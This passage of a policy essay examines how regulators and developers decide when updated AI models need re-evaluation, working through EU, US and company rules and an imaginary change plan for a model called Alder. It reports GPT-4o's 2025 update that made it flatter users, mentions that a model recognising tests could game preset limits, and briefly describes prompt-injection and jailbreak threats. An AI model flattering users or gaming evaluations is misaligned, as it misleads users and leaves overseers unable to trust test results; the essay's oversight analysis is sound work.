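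The mammography company retrains its classifier by hand, so the exception doesn't clearly apply to it. It may not need the exception, though. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels research centre, points out that the Act defines a substantial modification as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". A company that planned its quarterly retraining from the start could argue that the definition already excludes it. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised the series that includes the paper.)

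The Act requires less detail than the FDA. The documentation must describe the planned changes and the technical means of keeping the system compliant, but the Act doesn't require a modification protocol with pass marks for each change. Outside review is also rarer. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, including recruitment and education, the provider does its own conformity assessment. A company that sells recruitment software could therefore write and approve its own list of permitted changes. For medical devices that count as high-risk, an outside certifier, called a *notified body*, does the assessment.

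CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad definition allows more changes without a new assessment. The FDA can reject a plan that is too vague, but a company that assesses itself has no such outside check, at least until a regulator investigates.

A planned change can also cause problems in another company's product. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate each patient's surgical risk and another to watch for deterioration after the operation. The second program sets its alarm thresholds partly by the first one's risk rating. The first program's maker recalibrates it under a declared plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose an 80-year-old who would have counted as high-risk now counts as low-risk. The second program, which its maker tested with the old ratings and has not changed,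 will be slower to raise an alarm for her. Probably neither company has made a substantial modification. A change to a general-purpose model can affect thousands of products in this way at once.

### When the rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws, including medical devices. The delay doesn't cover the part of the Act that contains Article 43, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But a conformity assessment checks a system against requirements that don't apply yet, so the article's exception for planned changes has little practical effect for now.

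The Omnibus also keeps a transitional rule for systems on the market before these dates. Most of them stay outside the high-risk rules until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". This gives companies a reason to delay improvements, since one significant redesign would bring a product under all the high-risk rules.

The law should eventually help companies that build on another company's model. The provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier will have to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The law doesn't mention notice of updates, but a provider could hardly keep its product compliant without that notice. A small company such as UpDoc could then point to a legal duty when it negotiates with a large developer.

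The rules are less clear when the supplier does update the model. CERRE describes a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model in its recruitment software with a newer version, which noticeably changes the software's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, was still preparing guidelines on such questions.

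CERRE observes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline to compare a later version with. The EU therefore needed a different rule for the models themselves.

### Updating a model report in the EU

That rule is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice for general-purpose models that covers the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The chapter's drafters expected it to cover only five to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties on 2 August 2026.

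Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed must send the AI Office a report explaining why the model's *systemic risks* are acceptable. These are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. The developer must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The code gives several examples:

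- The model's capabilities, *propensities* (what it tends to do) or *affordances* (such as the tools it can use) have changed materially, for instance through further training or more computing power per answer.
- People have begun to use the model in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Researchers have found much better ways to test for the risk.
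- A condition has occurred that the developer itself listed in the report as one that would invalidate its justification.

A developer that deliberately causes the change must complete the new assessment and report before releasing the changed model. If it learns of a problem afterwards, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete them.

Under the code, 20 business days, or about four weeks, is considered appropriate for most model evaluations. OpenAI released new versions of chat-latest at intervals of 23, 27 and 43 days in 2026, so two of the three intervals were shorter than that. A developer needs a new assessment only if the change is material, and it may keep any parts of the old one that are still appropriate. But frequent updates give a developer a strong incentive to conclude that each change is not material.

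The code has two safeguards against this. Developers must run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, which may be defined by time, training compute, stage of development or number of users. They must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, even if they know of no problem. They can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is similar enough to one they have already assessed.

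### Relying on an earlier model

Under the last exemption, a developer can use an earlier model's evaluation results for a new model. The code calls the earlier model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". The new model must meet three conditions for each risk. First, the developer foresees no materially different way the new model could cause the harm. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, the developer knows of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

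A device plan requires the mammography company to show that its new version isn't much worse at finding cancer. Under this comparison, the model developer has to show instead that its new version isn't much better at dangerous tasks such as designing a pathogen, so an update that made the model less reliable could pass easily.

Small gains could still add up if each model served as the reference for the next. The code seems to prevent this by requiring a reference model to have gone through the full risk assessment. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled an earlier one wouldn't obviously qualify. On that reading, developers always compare new versions with one they assessed fully, much like the Baseline policy in the bio-creep simulations.

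One large gap in the code is that any model released before its publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This probably matters less each year, since the newest models are far more capable than those of mid-2025 and don't qualify as similar. The exemption is more useful for smaller and cheaper models, which also don't need the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires.

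### A third of the original compute

Many companies further train a general-purpose model that another developer built. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes responsible for the resulting model as its provider if the modification uses "more than one-third of the original model's training compute". If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

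The amount of compute used to change a model is a poor guide to the effect of the change. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company can use almost 10²⁵ FLOP on further training before it becomes a provider. Yet brief training on harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training.

The Commission designed the test to allocate legal duties, not to decide when earlier evaluations stop being valid. It would make little sense for a hospital that adapts a model to its own terminology to take on OpenAI's duties. Even a company whose modification exceeds the threshold is responsible only for that modification. But if the modification falls below the threshold, these rules don't require the company that made it to test the model again.

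The test doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), another law firm's summary, says that anything the original developer later adds to its model is part of the same model's life, "never a new model". The developer's duties for the model continue, so it can't escape them by calling an update minor. GPT-4o and its five major updates in its first year would therefore have counted as one model.

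### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to publish a framework that explains how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". This is partly sensible, because legislators could hardly have chosen a technical threshold that would stay useful for long. The public can also read a developer's rule and complain if the developer ignores it, but the developer can write a rule that few updates will meet.

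New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law, and it takes the same approach to new and substantially modified models.

Both laws mainly make developers disclose their assessments. A developer that reports a substantial modification doesn't need anyone's permission to release it.

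### The developers' own frameworks

The leading developers had begun to write such rules for themselves before any of these laws. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes their commitments to test whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. Each developer's policy also has to specify when to repeat the tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares these policies and lists the versions in use in November 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0.

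Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had the simplest triggers. The company would test again after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods, so a model that learns twice as much from the same number of operations counts as having had twice the compute. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold threshold but lengthened the interval to six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and new tools, measured in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

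Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months, and adds an analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those in the last report. The main triggers are therefore the reporting schedule and the company's own judgment of capability.

Google DeepMind also first based its rule on compute. In 2024, it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Under version 3.0 of its framework, it assesses a new frontier model before the first outside release. It assesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

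OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and new conditions of use, such as letting customers fine-tune the model, that mean an earlier report no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes further reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The review before staff use is valuable because a model can do damage inside the company before any customer sees it.

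All three companies have moved away from fixed multiples of compute, or never relied on them in these versions. This is reasonable because developers now improve models a great deal after the main training run, which a multiple of training compute can miss. But "significantly more capable" leaves more to the company's judgment than a fourfold increase in compute, which outsiders could in principle check.

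### Would the GPT-4o update have triggered a new evaluation?

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is a useful test of these triggers, because it was plainly important and the company didn't foresee that it would be. Most of the rules didn't exist yet or wouldn't have covered the model, so the table covers the hypothetical case in which each applied.

| What the trigger measures | Examples | Would the update have set it off? |
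|---|---|---|
| Compute | The EU's one-third test; Anthropic's former fourfold rule | No |
| Elapsed time | The EU's six-month update; Anthropic's regular risk reports | Only by coincidence |
| Capability | Google DeepMind's rule for later versions; OpenAI's rule for updates | Probably not |
| A release event | OpenAI's November 2026 reviews | Yes, if the reviews cover updates to released models |
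| The developer's judgment | "Materially undermined" in the EU code; "substantially modified" in California | Probably not before release |

OpenAI hasn't published how much compute the update used, but adjusting a finished model's personality normally takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it originally. The one-third test wouldn't have applied to OpenAI anyway, because OpenAI was the original developer.

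Testing on a fixed schedule does better in one respect, because it happens whether or not anybody suspects a problem. It suits slow or permanent changes, but it would probably have missed the faulty version, which was in use for about five days. A test on a random day in each six-month period would have fallen within those five days less than 3% of the time.

Capability triggers would have missed the update because it changed how GPT-4o treated people more than what it could do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 came out nine days before the release began and was already in force, but flattery wasn't one of the dangers it tracked. The EU code is better here because it explicitly includes changes in propensities, though the developer must still connect the change to a systemic risk. The code's entry on manipulation concerns "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, which doesn't fit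 unintended flattery well. A developer could more easily have connected the update to public mental health, which the code mentions among broader risks.

The triggers based on judgment would also have failed, because OpenAI expected a subtle change and so probably would not have called it a substantial modification or decided that it undermined an earlier safety case. A cautious company might have treated the expert testers' doubts as reasonable grounds for a new assessment. Users' complaints later made the grounds obvious, but the faulty version would have been gone by the time OpenAI had updated its report.

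Only a trigger based on release would reliably have required a new evaluation in time. In a sense there was one, because OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. But even a perfect trigger can't make up for a missing test, and OpenAI's tests did not include one for sycophancy.

A release trigger also depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI could review every new set of weights without reviewing an edit to the system prompt or a shorter default thinking time. A release trigger also wouldn't have helped with Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, because the fault wasn't a deliberate change. A sensible rule would require a short set of tests before every deliberate change, including changes to prompts and settings, and a full evaluation when the test results change or six months have passed. Developers would also need continuous monitoring to catch accidental changes.

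### Triggers and envelopes

Even this combination would only determine when the developer has to test, so it couldn't replace a modification envelope, whose purpose is to limit what the developer may change.

Suppose the only rule were that the mammography company had to retest its program every six months. It could retrain the classifier in January, adapt it for men in February, and start using it on ultrasound images in March, without testing any of these changes until June. Under its change control plan, it could release the retrained classifier as soon as it passed the agreed test, but it couldn't make the other two changes without a new submission, however well they performed.

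The two kinds of rule also treat unforeseen changes differently. Under a trigger rule, the developer may release a change that sets off no trigger and keep relying on the old result, whereas approval under an envelope covers only the changes it lists. If an envelope had listed the permitted training signals and left out user ratings, OpenAI would have needed a new review for the GPT-4o update, even if it expected the effect to be subtle. That envelope would also have delayed many harmless experiments. If it had included user ratings, the update would have passed unless the agreed tests covered sycophancy.

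Device law uses both triggers and envelopes. The requirement to file when a change "could significantly affect" safety is a trigger, and the change control plan is an envelope that exempts listed changes from that requirement. Article 43 has the same structure. The rules for general-purpose models are almost all triggers. The exemption for similarly safe models comes closest to an envelope, but it depends on the finished model's scores, and the developer can use any method to reach them.

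The EU code requires some of the information needed to define an envelope of planned changes. In the model report, the developer must describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would fail. These disclosures partly resemble the FDA's description of modifications and impact assessment. But the AI Office doesn't authorise the planned changes, and the developer doesn't have to attach a test to each one and may change its plans without asking the Office.

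## A change plan for a general-purpose model, worked through

A developer could declare a modification envelope for its model without a new law. It could write a change control plan, ask someone outside the company to approve it, and publish it with the model's evaluation results. Several researchers have proposed something like this or designed parts of it.

### Proposals so far

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI and rates the FDA's change control plans as the most transferable innovation. Rost suggests that developers' safety policies could fix capability thresholds, evaluation methods and the conditions for outside review in advance, and that any change beyond those limits should automatically involve a regulator. Existing policies attempt some of this, but developers enforce them themselves, so they lack the outside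 check that makes the FDA's plans valuable. Rost also warns that a model able to recognise tests could game limits set in advance.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, offer the closest technical proposal. Before training, the developer declares a region, meaning the kinds of input on which an update should change the model's decisions. It publishes a *hash* of the declaration, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later edit. It then gives the old and new models the same real requests and counts how often their decisions differ outside the region, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. If the two models never differ there, 172 requests are enough to certify a rate below 2%. The limits add up, so four updates that each change decisions on at most 1% of requests outside their own regions can together change at most 4% outside all of them.

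This works for decisions such as multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, regrouping the requests on the server changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's answers, and none of the updates could be certified. A plan for a chat model therefore has to set limits on something else, such as test scores.

Two other proposals match scrutiny to the change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) would require a full re-evaluation after a shift in capabilities or refusals, new documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and a logged disclosure whenever the developer changes a component such as a filter or system prompt. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, which summarises research by the Future Society, a nonprofit, would require comprehensive assessments for new features and capabilities, and simpler assessments or none for minor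 improvements. But someone has to classify each update before knowing its effects, and OpenAI might well have classified the flattering GPT-4o update as minor.

### What the developer may change

The model, developer and figures in this example plan are imaginary. Suppose a developer releases a chat model called Alder 1.0 in January. An outside evaluator publishes the model's scores on five tests and the findings of experts who spent two weeks trying to get around its safeguards. The developer wants the scores to remain valid while it makes small improvements, so it writes a plan with the FDA's three parts.

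The description of modifications permits three kinds of change:

- The developer may edit the system prompt to alter the model's tone, format or background information, but not its rules on dangerous requests.
- It may train the same base model further, using up to 0.1% of the original training compute, on written examples and ratings from paid reviewers.
- It may store the weights with 8 bits each instead of 16, to make the model cheaper to run.

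Everything else falls outside the plan, including a new base model, new tools and a shorter default reasoning time.

In practice, the entry on training would need more detail. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) provides terms for specifying what changes, for what purpose, with what data, for how long, in how much of the system and on what type of model. Its sample clause for a medical device permits a particular family of low-compute training techniques, using at least 200 labelled examples, whereas a vaguer plan might read "the model may be fine-tuned".

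Such details let an outsider check whether a change was on the list, but only the tests can measure its effect.

### Tests, limits and going back

The modification protocol specifies five tests, each with 4,000 items. It requires comparing every new version with Alder 1.0, so small losses can't add up unnoticed.

| What the test measures | Alder 1.0 | Limit for a new version |
|---|---|---|
| General questions answered correctly | 84% | 1.5 points lower |
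| Medical questions answered correctly | 90% | 1.5 points lower |
| Dangerous requests refused | 98% | 1 point lower |
| Users' false beliefs endorsed | 6% | 2 points higher |
| Questions about making weapons answered correctly | 40% | 2 points higher |

The last limit works in the opposite direction from the first two, because the evaluator wants to know whether the model has become better at something dangerous.

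The developer may submit five candidates during the life of the plan, including any that fail. The evaluator tests each at the 1% level, which keeps the chance of ever accepting a version that breaks a particular limit below about 5%. A candidate has to pass all five tests, so the number of tests doesn't raise this risk. A developer that updated its model as often as OpenAI updates chat-latest would need a plan with more candidates and stricter tests.

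The evaluator asks each question three times, the minimum that *Beyond the Mean* recommends, and takes the majority result. In the refusal test, however, one harmful answer out of three counts as a failure, because an attacker can ask again.

Before each test, the evaluator replaces a quarter of the items with new ones that the developer hasn't seen. The evaluator reports the scores on these separately. Alder 1.0 has to answer the new items too, so the developer must keep it running for as long as the plan lasts.

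A language model grades most of the answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's device guidance sets no validation thresholds for such graders, so the plan needs its own rules. The evaluator uses the same grader for both versions, and the developer may not use that grader in training. People then check every item where the two versions got different grades, plus a random sample of the rest in case the grader missed the same kind of error in both versions.

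A version that passes goes to 5% of users for a week before everyone gets it. The evaluator repeats the tests on the live service, because a fault in the servers wouldn't show up in a test of the weights. If the live service breaks a limit, the developer has to restore the previous version within 24 hours.

### Changes in combination

The impact assessment has to consider how the three kinds of change might interact. A prompt that asks for encouragement and training that rewards warmth might each have little effect, but together they might make the model agree with almost anything. OpenAI suspected this kind of interaction in the GPT-4o update.

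The evaluator tests each candidate as a complete system, including all earlier changes, because that is what users will get. But a failed test may not show which change was responsible. Anthropic had this difficulty with the three changes to Claude Code in 2026, which together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The plan therefore allows only one kind of change per update and requires at least two weeks between releases.

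Undoing a change can also create a new combination. Suppose the developer edits the prompt, trains the model with the edited prompt, and then removes the edit. Nobody has tested the trained model with the old prompt. So going back means restoring a complete earlier version rather than removing one part of the current one.

### Three updates

In February, the developer submits a version with 8-bit weights. In March, it submits one trained to be warmer, using 0.02% of the original compute. In April, it adds web search. The table gives the estimated change from Alder 1.0 in percentage points, with the worst plausible value in brackets.

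| Test | Limit | 8-bit weights | Warmer training | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | −1.5 | −0.4 (−1.2) | +0.6 (−0.3) | +4.0 (+3.0) |
| Medical questions | −1.5 | −0.3 (−1.0) | −0.5 (−1.3) | +2.5 (+1.6) |
| Dangerous requests refused | −1.0 | −0.1 (−0.4) | −0.2 (−0.6) | −0.2 (−0.6) |
| False beliefs endorsed | +2.0 | +0.1 (+0.6) | **+1.5 (+2.2)** | −0.4 (+0.1) |
| Weapons questions | +2.0 | −0.2 (+0.6) | +0.1 (+0.9) | +1.0 (+1.9) |

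**The 8-bit version passes.** It gets 96 general questions wrong that Alder 1.0 got right, and 80 right that Alder 1.0 got wrong. Its score falls by 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.33. At the 1% level, the worst plausible change is −0.4 − 2.326 × 0.33 = −1.2 points, which is within the limit. The developer releases the version as Alder 1.1.

All five scores still count, but as limits instead of exact figures. A hospital that read "90% on medical questions" in January can now rely on at least 88.5%. The experts' findings about the safeguards no longer count, because the plan has no test that could show whether a new attack would work on the 8-bit model. The developer publishes the date and nature of the change, the five results, and a note that the experts tested only Alder 1.0.

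**The warmer version fails.** It endorses false beliefs 7.5% of the time, up from 6%. That rise is within the limit, but the test can't rule out a rise of 2.2 points, which would exceed it. A larger test might have cleared the same model, but if the developer could order one after every narrow failure, some bad versions would eventually pass by luck. The developer can instead retrain the model and submit it again, which uses another of its five attempts.

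Users keep Alder 1.1, so every result that was valid before remains valid. The developer publishes the failure, including the size of the change. Companies dislike doing this, but without these records outsiders couldn't tell how many attempts a version needed to pass.

If the developer released the warmer version anyway, all five scores would lapse, including the four within their limits. If only the fifth lapsed, the developer could accept a broken limit each time it wanted to release a popular update.

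**The version with web search falls outside the description.** It passes every test and answers far more general questions correctly. But because Alder 1.0 couldn't read web pages, the tests include none with hidden instructions telling the model to reveal a user's private information.

According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), an update requires evaluators to re-examine only the evidence whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. The evaluator can therefore reuse the questions, answer keys and scoring rules, but the January scores do not apply to Alder with search. They still apply to customers who use Alder 1.1 without search, as long as the developer keeps offering that option. The developer publishes a notice that no current evaluation covers search, along with the date by which it expects one.

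The developer may still release the search tool at once. A device maker in this position would have to wait for the FDA, but Alder's plan determines only which evaluation results remain valid. That makes it much weaker than a device plan, but much easier for a developer to accept.

### What an evaluation report would add

The January report would need three extra entries: the exact version, the envelope and an expiry date. For Alder, they might read as follows:

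- **Version:** Alder 1.0, with 16-bit weights, the default system prompt of 11 January, no tools, and a hash of the weights, prompt and filter settings.
- **Envelope:** the five scores remain valid, within the stated limits, for versions released under change plan 1. The experts' findings apply to Alder 1.0 only.
- **Expiry:** 11 July, or earlier if the developer releases a version that breaks the plan. The developer must arrange the next evaluation.

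Even the first entry would improve on current practice. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that only Anthropic named the evaluated model by a fixed identifier that customers could also use. Even Anthropic reported some figures as the highest score among several internal versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't match them to the names customers use, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the report.

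A hash only partly solves this. Replicate, which hosts models for others, identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can return to the same one. Alder's developer keeps the model's weights secret, so outsiders can't compute the hash. The hash would still stop the developer from later claiming that the evaluator had tested a different version, and an inspector with access to the servers could check it.

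Under CONSORT-AI, an extension of the main guideline for reporting clinical trials, researchers should state which version of an AI algorithm they used. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) similarly advises evaluators to specify a locked version instead of one that the developer continually updates. Readers then know what the researchers tested. A doctor who reads the trial two years later also needs to know whether the result applies to the version now on sale. The envelope and the expiry date are meant to provide that information, which a version number can't.

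Other proposals for AI reporting come closer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a way to track versions, the events that would require revisiting an evaluation, and criteria for applying it to later models. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws on aircraft software certification, argues that a governance document should state which events invalidate it, when it expires even if none of them occur, and who must start the review. If nobody had the job of replacing Alder's report, people would probably go on quoting it after it expired.

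### How long a plan could last

Alder's plan lasts six months. One way to judge whether that is reasonable is to look at how quickly AI capabilities grow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an analysis by the evaluation group METR, estimated that the length of software task AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows by a factor of

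$$2^{6/3.6} \approx 3.2$$

in six months and by a factor of ten in a year. An estimate from METR (2026) in January put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, which gives a factor of 2.6 in six months.

These figures describe a succession of new models. Alder keeps the same base model, so its abilities shouldn't grow nearly this fast. But a result can become outdated even if the model stays the same. By July, attackers will have stronger models to help them find ways around Alder's safeguards, and other companies will have built better software for getting it to complete long tasks. Evaluators will also have learned about dangers that nobody thought to test for in January. But some criminals will have moved to newer, more capable models, so Alder's weaknesses may matter less.

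The pace may also be slower outside benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies reported. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. If real use matters more than benchmarks, a plan could last somewhat longer.

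Six months seems about right as the expiry period for the five scores, although no growth rate implies a particular date. If the period is too short, the developer pays for an unnecessary round of tests, which is a smaller problem than people relying on an outdated result. A year would be hard to defend because the tools available to attackers might improve tenfold in that time. The experts' findings about the safeguards should probably expire sooner, perhaps after three months, even if the developer changes nothing.

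### Freezing, declaring and detecting

A change plan is one way to deal with updates. Developers could also keep frozen snapshots of the model for evaluators, or outsiders could watch for changes themselves.

| | Cost | Coverage | Reliance on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen snapshots | The developer has to keep old models running | The tested version only, which most users may have left | Moderate: it must leave the snapshot and its servers unchanged |
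| Declared changes | Perhaps $50,000 per update for new test items | Deliberate changes on the list, including changes in apps | High: it must declare every change |
| Outside detection | From cents to hundreds of dollars a year for each service | Any change large enough to notice, but only where the monitor looks | Low, though it can restrict access |

The figure for declared changes is based on a cost of $10 to write and check each of the 5,000 new items. Running the model costs little in comparison. Alder's developer could therefore spend $250,000 in six months, which is trivial for a leading company but might be too much for a small one.

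Freezing a model gives the cleanest evidence, but if most people use the newest version in an app, an accurate score for an old snapshot doesn't help them much. Services also retire snapshots, though not all at the same time. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon planned to keep the model for another 143 days.

Detection depends least on trust, but a developer can make it harder. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either directly or through wider bans on competing uses that could plausibly cover it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing. Detection also comes too late to protect the first users of a changed model.

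Alder's plan uses all three methods. The evaluator can't compare new versions with Alder 1.0 on fresh questions unless the developer keeps 1.0 frozen. Without outside monitoring, nobody could tell whether the developer was declaring every change. If a monitor detected a jump on 3 March and the public record showed no update that day, the evaluator would know to ask the developer about it. Comparing the three methods therefore matters most for a developer that will use only one. For a company that builds on the model, a long-lived frozen snapshot is probably the most useful, because the company can test the replacement before its own users see it.

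If the supplier offers none of these, *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests that the company using the model write down how the model may behave, test for the risks that matter to its product, and block updates that fail. But the company can block an update only if the supplier lets it stay on the old version.

### Who could approve the plan

No agency, not even the EU's AI Office, can approve or reject a plan like Alder's as the FDA can a device maker's. *Update Opacity* (2026) suggests that developers could adopt the AI Act's rules on change as a voluntary assurance scheme, even for systems the law doesn't require them to cover.

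A voluntary scheme still needs someone other than the developer who can reject a plan or act on a breach. The outside evaluator is the obvious candidate, since it produced the results that the plan is meant to preserve. It could refuse to let the developer cite those results for later versions unless it had approved the plan, and publicly withdraw them if the developer broke the plan. Large customers could go further by writing the plan into their contracts, with a right to compensation or to leave early if it was broken. Neither could order a recall, but losing a hospital chain or a bank as a customer might be a sufficient penalty for an ordinary breach.

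If the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. A group of customers could share the cost instead, or a government institute could approve plans for the most capable models. The institute seems better for tests that concern weapons, because most customers care much more about whether the model does their work well.

The approver also needs access to confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can work and what the public loses. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. For Alder, the evaluator could keep the training data and test items confidential,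 but the permitted changes, limits and results should always be public. Without them, an outsider couldn't tell whether an update had stayed within the plan.

Somebody also has to check the plan itself for changes. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks, describes one framework in which the developer replaced a promise to enable outside research and government access with a weaker, discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. The developer didn't mention this change in its account of the revision. Publishing a hash of the plan would expose an edit like this, and the approver should have to agree to any new version.

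A developer would accept these terms mainly because the alternative to a plan may be more testing. The Future Society's researchers analysed 143 updates by five developers between October 2023 and January 2025, or about 29 each. If every update had needed a four-week evaluation, a developer running them one after another would have spent about 114 weeks testing 16 months' worth of updates. A plan lets the developer run a shorter, agreed set of tests and keep citing its earlier results. Hospitals and device makers would also have a reason to prefer its model, since they could find out in advance what might change.

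These benefits may not be enough to persuade a developer to adopt a plan. Developers currently lose few customers when they quietly update a model, and one that adopted a plan would have to publish its failures while competitors could hide theirs. The first plans will probably cover a stable version sold to businesses, which ask for such assurances and may pay for them, rather than the chat app that most people use.

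### Urgent security fixes

The strongest practical objection is that some changes can't wait for five tests of 4,000 items. Suppose somebody publishes a phrase that makes Alder explain how to build a bomb. The developer can write a filter against it within hours, and shouldn't spend days testing the filter before deploying it.

The plan governs evaluation results, not permission to release, so the developer can install the filter immediately. But the January scores may no longer hold, because a rushed filter can cause harm too. If this one also blocks 3% of the medical questions that Alder would have answered correctly, the medical score falls from 90% to 87.3%, well below the limit.

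An emergency clause could deal with this by letting the developer add a filter, switch off a tool or restore an earlier version without testing the change first. The developer tells the evaluator within 24 hours what it did, and tells the public that it has made an urgent change, though it can withhold details that would help attackers. The five scores are then marked as provisional in the report. The evaluator runs the tests within five working days. If the system passes, the scores count again. If it fails, the developer has two weeks to find a better fix before the scores lapse.

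The clause covers only changes that restrict what the model does, so the developer can't use it to release new weights or features. Restoring an earlier version also needs care, because the old version may contain a security hole that a later version fixed.

A developer might still call an ordinary change urgent. Device law limits this by exempting a cybersecurity patch only if it does nothing else, and the evaluator could apply the same test to urgent changes after they are made. The evaluator could also suspend the clause after, say, three emergencies in six months, since a model that needs more urgent fixes than that should probably have a new evaluation anyway.

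## Whether limits on a change also limit its effects

Alder's imaginary plan limits what the developer may change and then tests five kinds of result. It relies on an assumption from device regulation, that a small, well-described change has small, foreseeable effects. If this is true, five tests may be enough. The assumption usually holds for a mammography program, but there is good evidence that it can fail for a language model.

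### What intended use and a reference standard do

When the mammography company retrains its classifier, the new version differs from the old one in many ways. It might give a different score to an X-ray of a knee or a photograph of a cat. The company doesn't need to check those images, because the program's intended use is to read screening mammograms. The intended use limits which effects the company has to test for and where it should look for test cases. The company can then use the reference standard to judge whether each changed answer is better or worse. If a biopsy finds cancer, for example, the version that flagged the image was right.

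A general-purpose model has no intended use to narrow down which effects evaluators need to check, so almost any change in its answers could matter to someone. Often there is also no reference standard for judging those answers. Testers can check a drug dose or a sum, but if a user asks whether to leave a marriage, two careful graders may disagree, and no further test can show which of them is right. Testers then tend to rely on what people prefer. OpenAI did this when it trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model learned to flatter users. When a question has no reference standard, an evaluator may be able to show that an update changed the answers but not that it made them worse.

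One reply is to write each plan for a single use. Suppose a hospital uses Alder only to draft discharge letters. It can sample real letters and have doctors check every drug and dose against the patient's record. If an update changes how Alder writes poetry, the hospital can ignore that change. I think this approach is right for most products, and it is close to how the FDA wants companies to test finished devices. Covering all of Alder's customers would take thousands of plans, but each customer knows its own use better than the developer does.

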